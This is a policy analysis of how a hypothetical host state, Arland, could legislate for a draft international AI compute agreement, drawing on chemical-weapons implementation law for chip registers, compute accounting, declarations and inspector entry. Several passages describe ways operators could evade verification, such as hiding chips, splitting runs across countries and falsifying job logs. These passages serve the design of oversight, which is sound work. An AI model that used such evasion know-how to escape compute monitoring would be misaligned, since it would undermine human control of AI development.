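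The definition of a cluster also affects who should have the duty. Under the draft, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they work together on a task. If three companies each rented space in the same building for an eight-chip server, the servers would form one cluster over the limit, even though no company had more than eight chips. A law that put the duty on chip owners could miss that cluster, so the building's operator seems a better choice.

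The limits on training do not control what finished models do. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of doing much themselves to advance superintelligence, and they warn that controls on running models would be more invasive. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a drafter today should include a power to regulate how operators and customers run models, even if the ministry does not use it at first.

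### The limits in practice

Sixteen H100s working at full speed perform 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. Dividing 10²² by this figure gives 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days. Chips rarely work at full speed in training, and at 40 percent use the run would take about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years at full speed and five years at 40 percent. (Scher and colleagues also arrive at 7.3 days, but they assume less precise arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, at 50 percent use.)

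A company with exactly 16 H100s would not have to keep them in a declared facility, yet within three weeks it could complete a training run that needs approval. The duty to report training runs therefore has to apply to everyone in the country, not just operators of declared facilities.

The numbers are very different for a large data center. Suppose an invented host state, Arland, has no chip industry and one large AI site. A foreign company owns and operates the site, which can draw 100 megawatts, and rents out the chips to customers in several countries. Scher and colleagues put the power use of one H100 at 700 watts, so 100 megawatts could power at most about 143,000 of them. The real number would be lower because cooling, networking and other equipment also need power. If we assume for this example that they use as much power as the chips, the site could power about 71,000 H100s.

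At 40 percent utilization, 71,000 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about six minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours. Any plausible threshold would cover this site, so the exact number Arland's parliament chooses would not affect the country's largest operator. It would matter mainly to universities and smaller companies. Requiring approval before a run starts matters much more, because a prohibited run could finish overnight.

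### Military sites and the national authority

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have data centers too, and may want no monitoring. Scher and colleagues do not exempt them, but their draft allows different methods for sensitive sites, such as more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They acknowledge that other states may see this as unfair.

A full exemption in the national law would be simpler but easy to abuse. A company might rent part of its building to an army and then turn inspectors away from all of it. The law could limit this by requiring a named minister to certify each sensitive site and notify the treaty body, which would then apply the special methods. In Arland, the army renting the chips might be foreign, so the law would also need to settle whether another government's secrets can justify special treatment.

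Several bodies could serve as Arland's national authority. The digital ministry probably knows the operator best, but may have spent years persuading it to come to Arland. The export control office knows about chips that cross the border, but perhaps little about how they are used afterwards. An energy regulator could check power use, but might never have handled secret information. The Council of Europe's convention requires overseers to be independent and impartial, with enough powers, expertise and resources. By that standard, a new unit outside whichever ministry attracts investment looks safest, though in a small country it may have to borrow its engineers.

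Even with a single large site, Arland would need more than the one or two officials who are enough in a country with little chemical industry. Someone would have to be on call at all times, because the draft requires a state to acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours, explain itself within five days and open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection.

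The law must also specify whose inspectors the authority will deal with. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the facility and approve each monitored run in writing. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It*, would instead set up an international agency with its own staff. Arland's parliament might find it easier to give powers to an agency Arland belongs to than to officials of two foreign governments.

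### Thresholds in the act or in regulations

Researchers disagree on whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that governments would raise over time so that the rules covered only a few of the largest systems. Scher and colleagues expect pressure to lower thresholds. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To keep up, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below two within two years. Their ban on research is meant to prevent these improvements, but they do not assume it would work perfectly.

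If parliament writes the threshold into the act, companies can find it easily and only another vote can change it. This protects small users, whose office computers might otherwise become regulated sites. But the draft lets the Technical Body's Director-General change thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The slow updating of the chemical schedules suggests that few parliaments could amend an act in that time.

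As with the chemical schedules, the act could instead refer directly to whatever the treaty body sets. But a council run by the United States and China could then immediately change what counts as a crime in Arland, and Arland would have no vote. Direct reference would be somewhat easier to defend under the related draft, in which all parties elect ten of the council's fifteen members.

Regulations within limits set by parliament seem the best compromise. The act would contain the duties, the offences and a range for the threshold, and a minister would set the threshold within that range. An emergency change could bind an operator as soon as the ministry notified the operator, which is easy when there is only one large site. If the treaty body moved the threshold outside the range, Arland would be in breach until parliament voted. Despite this drawback, a parliament may well insist on such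 limits before agreeing to prison sentences.

### Who should write a model law

The treaty body would know best what its inspectors need, and it could revise the model law when the rules changed. But it can't draft one until it exists, and the OPCW's 2010 kit came long after the Commonwealth and Argonne models.

The Security Council could reach every country at once if states accepted it as a legislator and no permanent member used its veto. But it has a poor record of producing detailed guidance. The 1540 Committee's reference guide, for example, was long delayed.

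A regional body can write a model law for countries with similar legal systems, and the Council of Europe has already negotiated an AI treaty. The European Union may also want a role. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. But data centers in different regions may serve the same customers, and an operator could exploit differences between regional model laws.

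An NGO could probably start soonest. VERTIC has long experience of fitting treaty duties into national law, but its work has been on weapons and materials, not computing. The people who have thought most about AI verification often lack that legal experience. The drafters at If Anyone Builds It say they are not well versed in international law, and a government that rejects their view of extinction risk may distrust any law they write.

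A sensible drafting team would combine an NGO that knows how to draft laws with AI engineers and government lawyers from a few host states. They could write the parts that almost any inspection agreement would need, and leave blanks for the thresholds and the inspectors. The treaty body could take over the text later. Like the OPCW's two kits, the model law could have a short version for countries with only small clusters and a longer one for countries like Arland.

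### Passing the law before the treaty

Under the draft, a state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its large clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. A country that only started on its law when the agreement took effect would probably miss this deadline. The United States needed more than two and a half years after the CWC took effect to finish its law and regulations. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement starts, and a ministry may need a statute to demand that information.

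Belfield also puts national rules first. In his plan, companies start by notifying their government before very large training runs. Reports on how data centers use their chips come later, perhaps followed by inspections. An international agency would then harmonize and monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. This import ban would give Arland a much stronger reason to legislate than the CWC gives its members, because Arland could not replace the chips in its data center without a law. It would also give the countries that make the chips a great deal of power over other countries' legislation.

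The main argument against legislating early is that the final treaty may differ from what the law assumed. Parliament would then have to amend a law it had just passed, and members may not want to spend time on it twice. An operator might also build its next site in a country without such a law. Still, a government can legislate for a treaty that is not yet in force. Australia passed its chemical weapons act in 1994, three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

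Arland could reduce the risk by bringing its act into force in stages. The national authority, the power to make regulations and perhaps a basic duty to declare large clusters would start at once. The limits on training, the inspectors' right of entry and the related penalties would start on the day the treaty took effect for Arland. An automatic start seems better than letting the minister choose the date, because a minister under pressure from the operator could keep putting it off.

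This only works if the treaty has a clear starting date, and none of the draft's fifteen articles explains how it would enter into force. Negotiators would need to add a rule, preferably with a waiting period long enough for parliaments to pass their laws. The CWC's drafters allowed at least two years. People who expect superintelligence soon may think that far too long. In November 2026 the UN chief also called for quick action, urging nations to set up AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Few of the parliaments that have dealt with chemical weapons laws could have met such a deadline starting from nothing, but one that had already passed a suitable act would mainly need to finish its regulations.

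## Making data center operators declare what they have

A data center inspection, like a chemical inspection, would start from a declaration, and private companies would have to supply most of the information in it.

### Declarations, records and notices in the chemical kit

Under the OPCW's 2010 kit, anyone who has carried out a listed activity or expects to do so must declare it, and so must anyone who ran a facility where it took place. If a company makes a Schedule 2 chemical in a rented plant, both the company and the plant's operator must therefore declare it. The overlap is useful because the authority can compare the two declarations.

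The same people must keep records, although the kit does not suggest for how long. They must also report any loss or theft of scheduled chemicals without delay.

A company that ignores these duties, or has never heard of them, will not declare anything. So if the authority has reason to believe that someone has information relevant to the state's declaration, or to carrying out the treaty or the act, the kit lets it send a notice requiring that person to provide it. The recipient can be anyone, including a bank or a shipping agent, and the clause does not require a court order. It also sets no deadline for a reply, so a drafter should add one.

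### A British declaration, from company to OPCW

The United Kingdom's national authority collects information from about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2026).

A British company whose plant used a large amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in 2024, and planned to go on using it, would have entered its 2024 figures in the authority's secure online database in early 2025. The authority combined the figures from all the companies and sent them to the OPCW through a secure exchange system. Later in the year the company would have reported its plans for 2026 in the same way.

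| UK declaration | Treaty deadline | Date sent |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 18 March 2025 |
| Planned Schedule 1 activities in 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Planned Schedule 2 and 3 activities in 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 23 September 2025 |

The authority sent these declarations 13 to 43 days before the treaty's deadline. It had to get the figures from companies even earlier, but sending the declarations early left some time to correct mistakes.

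Many other states submit their declarations late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that had declared activities for 2024 by the end of March 2026, but only 69 of them had met the deadline a year earlier. Kuwait's declaration arrived almost a year late. Only three states warned the OPCW that they might have trouble meeting the following year's deadline.

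The United Kingdom also asks for figures from companies that use very small amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. It passes these figures to the OPCW only as part of national totals. In 2025, 253 British organizations reported for the totals, while nine made full declarations on Schedule 2 chemicals and none did on Schedule 3. This creates a lot of paperwork for small users, but the government learns roughly how much of each chemical is in the country. A host state could ask owners of only a few AI chips to report in the same way.

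### Who should declare what

None of the companies that share a data center knows everything an authority would want to know. No treaty or draft appears to divide the duties among these companies in detail, so the table below is a suggestion.

| Company | What it probably knows | What it should declare |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Tenants, floor space, power connection | Tenants that run large clusters |
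| Operator | Chips on site, network, power use, direct customers | The chip register and a log of chip use |
| Owner of the chips | Purchases, serial numbers, leases | Sales, leases and movements of chips |
| Cloud customer | Code, data and planned size of a training run | Training runs above the reporting threshold |

The operator should have the main duty to declare, because it has staff in the host state and can count the chips. If the law also made the operator declare what every customer was training, the operator would have to read the customers' code or take their word for it.

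The kit's wording offers a way around this because it covers both the person who carries out an activity and the person who runs the facility. The operator would declare the chips and how long each customer used them, and the customer would declare the training run. If a customer reported a run of 10²² FLOP but used enough chip time for ten such runs, the authority would notice the discrepancy.

This is harder when the customer is abroad, as many customers of Arland's data centers would be. Arland's authority could send a foreign company a notice but might have no way to make it reply. It does have power over the operator, so the law could forbid the operator to start a large job until the customer had filed its declaration and received a reference number. The operator would need to see only the number.

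The operator's direct customer may also be a cloud company that rents the chips to others. Each reseller would then have to identify its own customers and pass on the reference number. Researchers have given these customer checks less attention than the location of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Seven included a register of chip locations, but only two required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were.

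A customer could also split one training run between data centers in different countries, so that each operator saw only part of it. The reference number should therefore belong to the training run rather than the site, so that the treaty body could add up the parts. This wouldn't catch a customer that declared each part as a separate project, so the authority would have to look for signs such as shared owners, a shared payment account or large data transfers between the sites.

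### The chip register

Scher and colleagues would require each state to compile a register of large clusters within 120 days. The register must list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and their interconnects, the links that carry data between chips. The state must update it at least every 90 days. The state must also give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, even within the country, and wait for approval.

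Suppose that the operator of Arland's site owns 51,000 of the 71,000 H100s there and leases the other 20,000 from a foreign investment fund. The site's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Arland's site |
|---|---|
| Location | Street address and coordinates; two halls |
| Type | Nvidia H100 |
| Quantity | 71,000, in 8,875 servers of eight chips each |
| Serial numbers | Attached file with one line per chip, giving its server and rack |
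| Interconnects | Links inside each server; network joining the servers in each hall; link between the halls, with speeds |
| Owners (added) | Operator, 51,000; investment fund, 20,000 |
| Condition (added) | 70,400 working, 600 broken |
| Power (added) | 100 megawatts |

The draft does not require the last three fields. If a chip disappears, the authority can use the ownership field to find out whom to ask. The condition of the chips matters because, under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. Without that rule, an operator could write off chips on paper, repair them and use them elsewhere.

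Serial numbers make the list hard to fake. If the register gave only a total, the operator could move 5,000 chips to another building and replace them with borrowed ones before a count. The interconnects show which chips could work together on one training run. Arland would have one cluster of 71,000 chips if a fast link joined the two halls, and perhaps two smaller clusters if not.

If the agreement took effect on 1 January 2030, Arland's register would be due by 1 May and its first update by 30 July. For a delivery of new chips planned for 1 September, Arland would have to give notice by 18 August. The operator's deadlines must be earlier than the treaty's so that the authority has time to check the information. An act might therefore give the operator 60 days for the first register and require 28 days' notice of a transfer.

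The draft sets a 120-day deadline, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues plan to register clusters in stages: those of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters could take until the second year, so negotiators would have to decide whether these are late after 120 days. The staged plan seems more realistic for small clusters, but it gives Arland much less time because its one large site would have to be registered on the first day. The operator would have to declare the site before the agreement took effect, which is another reason to pass the law early.

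As in the kit, the operator should also declare its plans. It probably knows about a new hall or a large chip order months ahead, so a yearly forecast would work for those. Year-ahead forecasts of training runs would mostly be guesses, and the draft sensibly asks for a report before each large run instead. The kit's rule on loss and theft also carries over easily, because a stolen server with eight chips is valuable and a thief could add it to a hidden cluster.

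### Accounting for the chips' time

A register of chips does not show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. The data center keeps a record of its chips' activities, outsiders check the record, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. (One chip working for one hour is one chip-hour.)

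This would be a demanding standard for a site as large as Arland's. In 90 days, 71,000 chips provide about 153 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, takes about 702,000 chip-hours at 40 percent of full speed, which is less than half a percent of the total. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 99.5 percent of its chips' time every quarter to rule out even one run at the limit. Idle chips, repairs and failed jobs could easily take up more than half a percent of that time.

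A quarterly summary would therefore be of little use. The operator would need to log each job, with the customer's reference number, the chips used, and the start and end times. It should also log idle and broken chips, with power readings to support the claim that they were idle. The law must specify how long to keep these logs, because companies may delete technical records once they no longer need them. Several years seems reasonable, since an authority may not learn of a hidden project until long after it has ended.

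An operator can log every job and still lie about what a job was. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some of the declared work in a data center that all sides trust, to see whether it matches the log. They call this "a tall order", because no such data center exists yet. Until one does, the log would mainly help inspectors decide what to ask about.

### Reporting powers that already exist

Some host states could build on reporting rules they already have. A 2023 revision of the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report publicly on their energy performance, according to the European Commission. Operators send figures on energy, water, waste heat and other matters to a European database.

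Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that an H100 uses roughly one kilowatt, so the 500-kilowatt threshold corresponds to about 500 chips. Many clusters of between 16 and 500 chips would fall below it. The duty also concerns energy, so an operator could comply without telling anyone how many AI chips it has or who uses them. Still, the database gives an authority a list of sites, and a government could add a few fields on chips to a form that operators already fill in.

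About 770 facilities, only about a third of the EU's data centers, took part in the reporting that the Commission analyzed in June 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Les énergies renouvelables représentent 87% de l'énergie consommée*. The technology news site Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. If operators have trouble reporting their electricity and water use, some will probably also have trouble listing every chip. A trial round before the agreement takes effect would help.

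The EU is now extending its scheme. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a common rating system for data centers, and it plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027 (European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026)). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the rating rules, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The law firm Philip Lee notes that the draft exempts data centers used exclusively for defence and civil protection. Such a full exemption would be too easy to abuse in an AI law.

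The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates the developer instead of the data center. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for documents and information, and under the Act's original timetable it could enforce such requests from August 2026. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the condition for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These duties cover part of what a cloud customer would have to declare. But the threshold is a thousand times higher than the draft agreement's reporting threshold, and the provider can give notice after training has passed it. The Commission's powers also depend on the provider's connection with the EU market, so a company that trained a model in Arland and kept it for internal use abroad might never come under them.

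The United States came closer to a register of clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from American companies that trained very large models or had very large clusters, or planned to within six months. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at the speed the draft agreement assumes. Arland's site would have been below that threshold. The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department appears never to have made the rule final. An act of parliament is harder to undo than an executive order, which is a good reason to put the basic duty to declare in the act.

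### Checking a declaration against other records

Arland makes no AI chips, so every AI chip in the country must have crossed its border, and customs records are the natural starting point. Two footnotes in the OPCW's kit suggest that states may want companies to report imports and exports of scheduled chemicals in advance, so that the authority can issue a clearance certificate. Arland could do the same for AI chips. Customs officers would release a shipment only with a certificate, which would give importers a reason to declare their chips.

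The authority could then compare imports with declarations. Suppose customs records show that 74,500 H100s have entered the country and 1,500 have left, so 73,000 should remain. The operator declares 71,000, and universities and small companies together report another 1,400. That leaves 600 chips unexplained, less than 1 percent of all imports. But at 40 percent of full speed, 600 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. If small owners did not have to report, the authority would have 2,000 chips to explain and could not tell how many were in ordinary offices.

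Electricity records would probably not find the 600 chips. The chips might draw about 0.84 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, or less than 1 percent of what the large site uses. If the operator had hidden them in one of its own halls, normal changes in demand could mask their power use. If they were in a separate building, their power use would resemble that of many ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and that a site of 100 fits into a 12-meter container.

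Power records are much better at exposing large gaps. If an operator declared only 40,000 chips while the site drew nearly 100 megawatts day and night, it would have to explain the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most undeclared sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This estimate rests mainly on one analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. An authority with access to local records also has an advantage over foreign observers who rely on satellites.

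Sales records could show which 600 chips are missing. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, with foreign inspectors checking samples. Arland could demand records from distributors on its own territory, but would need the treaty body or other governments to get records from chip makers abroad. It could then compare serial numbers to identify chips that a maker had shipped to Arland but nobody there had declared.

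Such records show who owns chips more often than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalog of large data centers covered sites with only 15 percent of the chips. The catalog was not meant to be complete, and a government could require owners to report much of what is missing. Smuggled chips are a more serious problem, since they may be missing from both customs and sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

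Once the authority has a list of missing serial numbers, it can send notices asking the distributor who bought the chips, the haulage company where it delivered them, and the electricity supplier whether that address has a new high-capacity connection. A law that allowed notices only to data center operators would not reach any of these companies. The authority should not treat every mismatch as cheating, because a clerk can mistype a serial number and customs officers may have recorded a shipment by weight or value instead of counting chips. Penalties for false declarations should depend partly on whether the company tried to correct its mistakes.

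### Trade secrets, customers and foreign law

Companies will object that a declaration gives away secrets. A rival could learn a lot from how many chips a company rents and when it plans a large training run. A list of exact locations and serial numbers would also help thieves.

The kit deals with this in a clause on confidential information. The national authority must treat information as confidential if the company asks it to, or if disclosure could be expected to harm the company or the operation of the treaty. Other people who receive information under the act must keep it confidential unless it is already public. The authority may disclose confidential information only with the company's consent, to carry out the treaty, to enforce the act or to deal with a public safety emergency. In a footnote, the OPCW suggests that states ensure companies can claim compensation for leaks. Governments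 can still publish totals, as the British government does when it tells parliament every year how many organizations made each kind of declaration.

This clause would protect Arland's operator from an official who sold the register to a competitor, but it would do less about disclosures that the treaty itself requires. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the Technical Body to protect commercial secrets, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A customer in Arland might compete with companies from both countries. If Arland copied the kit's exception for carrying out the treaty, its authority could lawfully send that customer's information to the Technical Body, which would have to pass it on to both countries.

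Arland can reduce the risk by collecting less. The chip register does not need customers' names, so the authority could keep those in Arland and give the treaty body only reference numbers, releasing a name if a specific concern arose. Training code and data are more sensitive. The draft requires access to both for larger runs, but it lets officials review them at the data center, under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and protections against copying. Arland's law should make on-site review the normal method, which would also protect patients or bank customers whose records are in the training data.

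The operator will probably have promised its customers confidentiality as well. The act should state that a declaration required by law does not breach a contract. That would protect the operator in Arland's courts, though a customer might still sue in another country.

A conflict with a foreign statute is harder to resolve, because Arland's parliament cannot change that statute. For example, China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The EU's data protection rules limit the recognition of foreign orders to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports those orders. An AI agreement could provide that support if negotiators drafted it to do so. The agreement could also require each party to remove legal obstacles that stop its companies from making declarations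 in other member states.

Arland would have to rely on its control of the site when dealing with companies from countries outside the agreement. It could require the operator to keep the chip register, job logs and customer records with a local subsidiary in Arland, so that the authority would not have to request documents from abroad. A customer whose home law prevented it from declaring a training run could not use chips in Arland for that run. Some customers would take their business elsewhere, and the operator would no doubt raise this with the government.

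The kit allows information to be shared with another state only if that state reciprocates and gives assurances about how it will use the information. International organizations need to give only the assurances. Arland could ask the Technical Body for these assurances before sending the first register, but under the present draft they would mean little unless the United States and China gave them too.

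## Letting inspectors into a data center

An operator can declare 71,000 chips and have only 60,000 in the building, so someone has to go in and check. The OPCW's 2010 kit covers entry to chemical plants in two pages of sample clauses, and much of the wording would also suit data centers.

### From notice to entry

Suppose the OPCW notifies a government that a team is coming to a private plant. The OPCW's clauses then lay down five steps:

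1. The government notifies the company as soon as possible and gives it a deadline for objecting.
2. If the company does not object in time, the law presumes that it consents.
3. If the company objects, the national authority applies for a search warrant on behalf of the inspectors and their escorts.
4. The court must grant the warrant if the inspection meets the treaty's conditions.
5. The company may appeal, but the inspection goes ahead in the meantime.

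The second step prevents a company from delaying an inspection by not answering a letter. In the fourth step, the court decides only whether the treaty allows the inspection, not whether the company has done anything wrong. The main condition for a routine inspection is that the plant handles, has handled or expects to handle chemicals the treaty covers. Challenge inspections can take place anywhere in the country.

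The clauses set no time limit for the objection or for the court's decision, so a drafter should add both limits. A government may have only 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, so the limits need to be set in hours.

The government also appoints an escort team, which meets the inspectors where they enter the country and stays with them until they leave. The escorts make sure the inspectors keep to the treaty's rules and the company meets its legal duties. The head of the team represents the state to both the inspectors and the company, so the inspectors do not have to argue with a plant manager about national law.

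Once the inspectors are inside, the company and its staff must cooperate. In particular, they must:

- let in the inspectors, the escorts and, in a challenge inspection, any observer
- show the relevant records and provide the information that the inspectors request
- take samples or let the inspectors take them, and allow photographs
- accept seals and continuous monitoring instruments, and tell the national authority immediately about anything that might affect the monitoring

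Most states parties also let their own officials inspect plants, according to the OPCW. These national inspections need no escort team. Their timing is also more flexible, so the law can let an appeal delay them. A host state could use national inspections of data centers to rehearse for the first international visit.

### American warrants and British authorisations

The United States gives its courts a larger role than the kit does, while the United Kingdom excludes its own courts until the inspection is over.

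| | United States, 1998 act | United Kingdom, 1996 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can permit entry without consent | A judge | A government minister |
| Routine inspection | Administrative warrant, with no suspicion needed | Minister's authorisation |
| Challenge inspection | Criminal warrant, based on probable cause | Minister's authorisation |
| Notice to the site | In writing, within six hours for routine inspections if possible | No period set; the occupier can ask to see the authorisation |
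| Who goes with the inspectors | Federal officials, including an FBI agent | An escort, with police help if the escort asks |

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets an owner or operator withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government's sworn statement covers a list of points, including that the treaty is in force, that the plant is one that has to report data, and that the OPCW selected it by the treaty's procedures. A Schedule 2 or 3 plant must not have had more than one routine inspection that year.

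Without consent, a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law.

The U.S. Code also bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator from accompanying the inspectors. This is probably meant to reassure companies that a treaty inspection will not lead to a pollution case. An AI law could similarly reassure operators by keeping tax inspectors out of inspections.

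Under the British *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the minister's authorisation describes the area and names the inspectors. The police may use reasonable force to help, and the minister can change the area during the inspection. Until the inspection ends, nobody may challenge the authorisation in court or bring any case that would delay the visit. This makes the process quick and predictable, but nobody outside the government reviews the decision before entry.

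Tanzman and Kellman's prototype statute combines Canada's warrant requirement with Britain's ban on court cases that would delay an inspection. Under the Canadian clause, officials can apply for a warrant in advance if they have reasonable grounds to expect to be refused entry, and they can enter without a warrant if the situation is too urgent to wait for one. Both options would be useful to a host state that had to open a suspected data center within a day.

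### Inspections without suspicion

The American act is complicated largely because of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (May 1978), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let safety inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant. The majority tried to limit its ruling to the facts of the case, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) argued that the reasoning applied equally to other inspection laws. Routine chemical inspections raise a similar problem, because the OPCW can choose a plant without suspecting it of anything.

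In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a government lawyer defended chemical weapons inspections before a Senate subcommittee. He expected most companies to consent, and a search with consent needs no warrant. For the others, the government could get an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a violation, only that officials follow reasonable standards in choosing whom to inspect. Businesses can also expect less privacy than people at home, especially in an industry as heavily regulated as chemicals, and the owner of a declared plant would know that inspectors might come.

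Inspections of undeclared sites were harder to defend. If the government needed a criminal warrant and lacked the evidence to get one, the inspection could not go ahead. The Justice Department argued that the United States would still be complying with the treaty, which lets a state take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it grants access for a challenge inspection. This solves the legal problem but weakens the treaty, because a cheater is most likely to use an undeclared site.

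Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, raised as a central objection that the government would have trouble meeting the warrant requirements, which made challenge inspections impractical. Other critics objected to the inspections more broadly. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* described the Fourth Amendment as an obvious difficulty. In testimony published by the Cato Institute, a witness agreed with a law professor that the procedures, as then written, transferred American sovereignty to an international organization.

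Another dispute was whether Congress could ban injunctions, which are court orders that could stop an inspection. Kellman and Tanzman proposed such a ban in 1994, with companies able to claim damages afterwards for an unconstitutional search. Rotunda (2017) quotes this proposal and rejects it, arguing that Congress cannot take away the courts' power to stop violations of the Fourth Amendment. Hersey and Ventura made the same objection to a 1997 bill with such a ban.

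The critics seem to have had some influence. The act's sections on procedures and warrants do not ban injunctions. They also require a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection without consent, although the Justice Department had thought an administrative warrant would be enough at declared plants.

The Justice Department's reasoning would probably also cover routine inspections of declared data centers if the law set a neutral way to choose the sites. For example, inspectors could visit every site above a certain size each quarter and choose among the rest by lot. The argument from heavy regulation is weaker for data centers than for chemical plants. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four industries as closely regulated enough for inspections without a warrant: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. That weakness matters less if the government gets a warrant.

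A suspected secret cluster would be harder to inspect in a country with rules like the American ones. The best evidence might come from a foreign intelligence agency that did not want the data center's owner to see it. The host state's law should therefore specify whether a judge can consider such evidence in private.

### How many states have access laws

Ninety-five states parties to the CWC reported in 2013 that their laws gave inspectors full access to facilities and the other powers they need. According to the OPCW, the number rose to 114 by July 2024 and to 118 by July 2025, or 61 percent of the 193 states parties. Another 12 reported partial powers in 2025, and the remaining 63 had none on record.

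Many of the 63 states probably have no plants to declare, and the OPCW requires access laws only from states that do. But another state can request a challenge inspection in any of the 63. The figures are self-reported, and they do not show whether a law would work if a company refused entry.

Over twelve years, 23 CWC countries adopted full access laws. Under an AI agreement, host states would need such laws sooner, because each would have at least one site to inspect from the first day.

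### What AI inspectors would need by law

Much of what researchers propose for AI resembles the chemical inspections. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centers, count the chips and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. If operators might move chips between visits, inspectors could also install cameras and controls around the site. This would require no new technology, although Scher and Thiergart expect getting access to be politically difficult.

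Other proposals depend on devices that stay in the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors that take readings such as power use. Both would help show whether the chips were doing the declared work. Many of these devices do not exist yet or still need testing. The paper also suggests interviewing staff. Interviews need no new technology, but their usefulness depends on whether people can lie without getting caught.

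Under Article X of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, a majority of the Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host state then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from the treaty body or a member state may watch the site and check people and vehicles leaving it. The treaty body could carry out up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country.

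| What inspectors would do | Who proposes it | What the law would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and check a sample against the register | Scher and Thiergart | Entry to every hall; opening servers to read serial numbers |
| Compare reports of chip use with the site and look for tampered chips | Belfield | Access to logs; close examination of chips |
| Install cameras and put seals on chips | Scher and Thiergart | Equipment left on private property |
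| Install network taps and sensors | Baker and colleagues | Changes to the operator's equipment; short shutdowns |
| Interview staff | Baker and colleagues | Staff free to talk despite confidentiality agreements |
| Enter a suspected site within 24 hours and check people leaving | *Article X* | A very fast warrant; searches outside the building |

The kit's clause on monitoring instruments is the closest precedent for the taps and sensors, but a network tap is more intrusive than a seal because it handles customers' data and could interrupt their work if it failed. The act should let the ministry approve types of device by regulation, after testing, limit the devices to measuring, and provide compensation for damage. Baker and colleagues urge caution with devices that could also enforce the rules, for instance by shutting chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such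 action.

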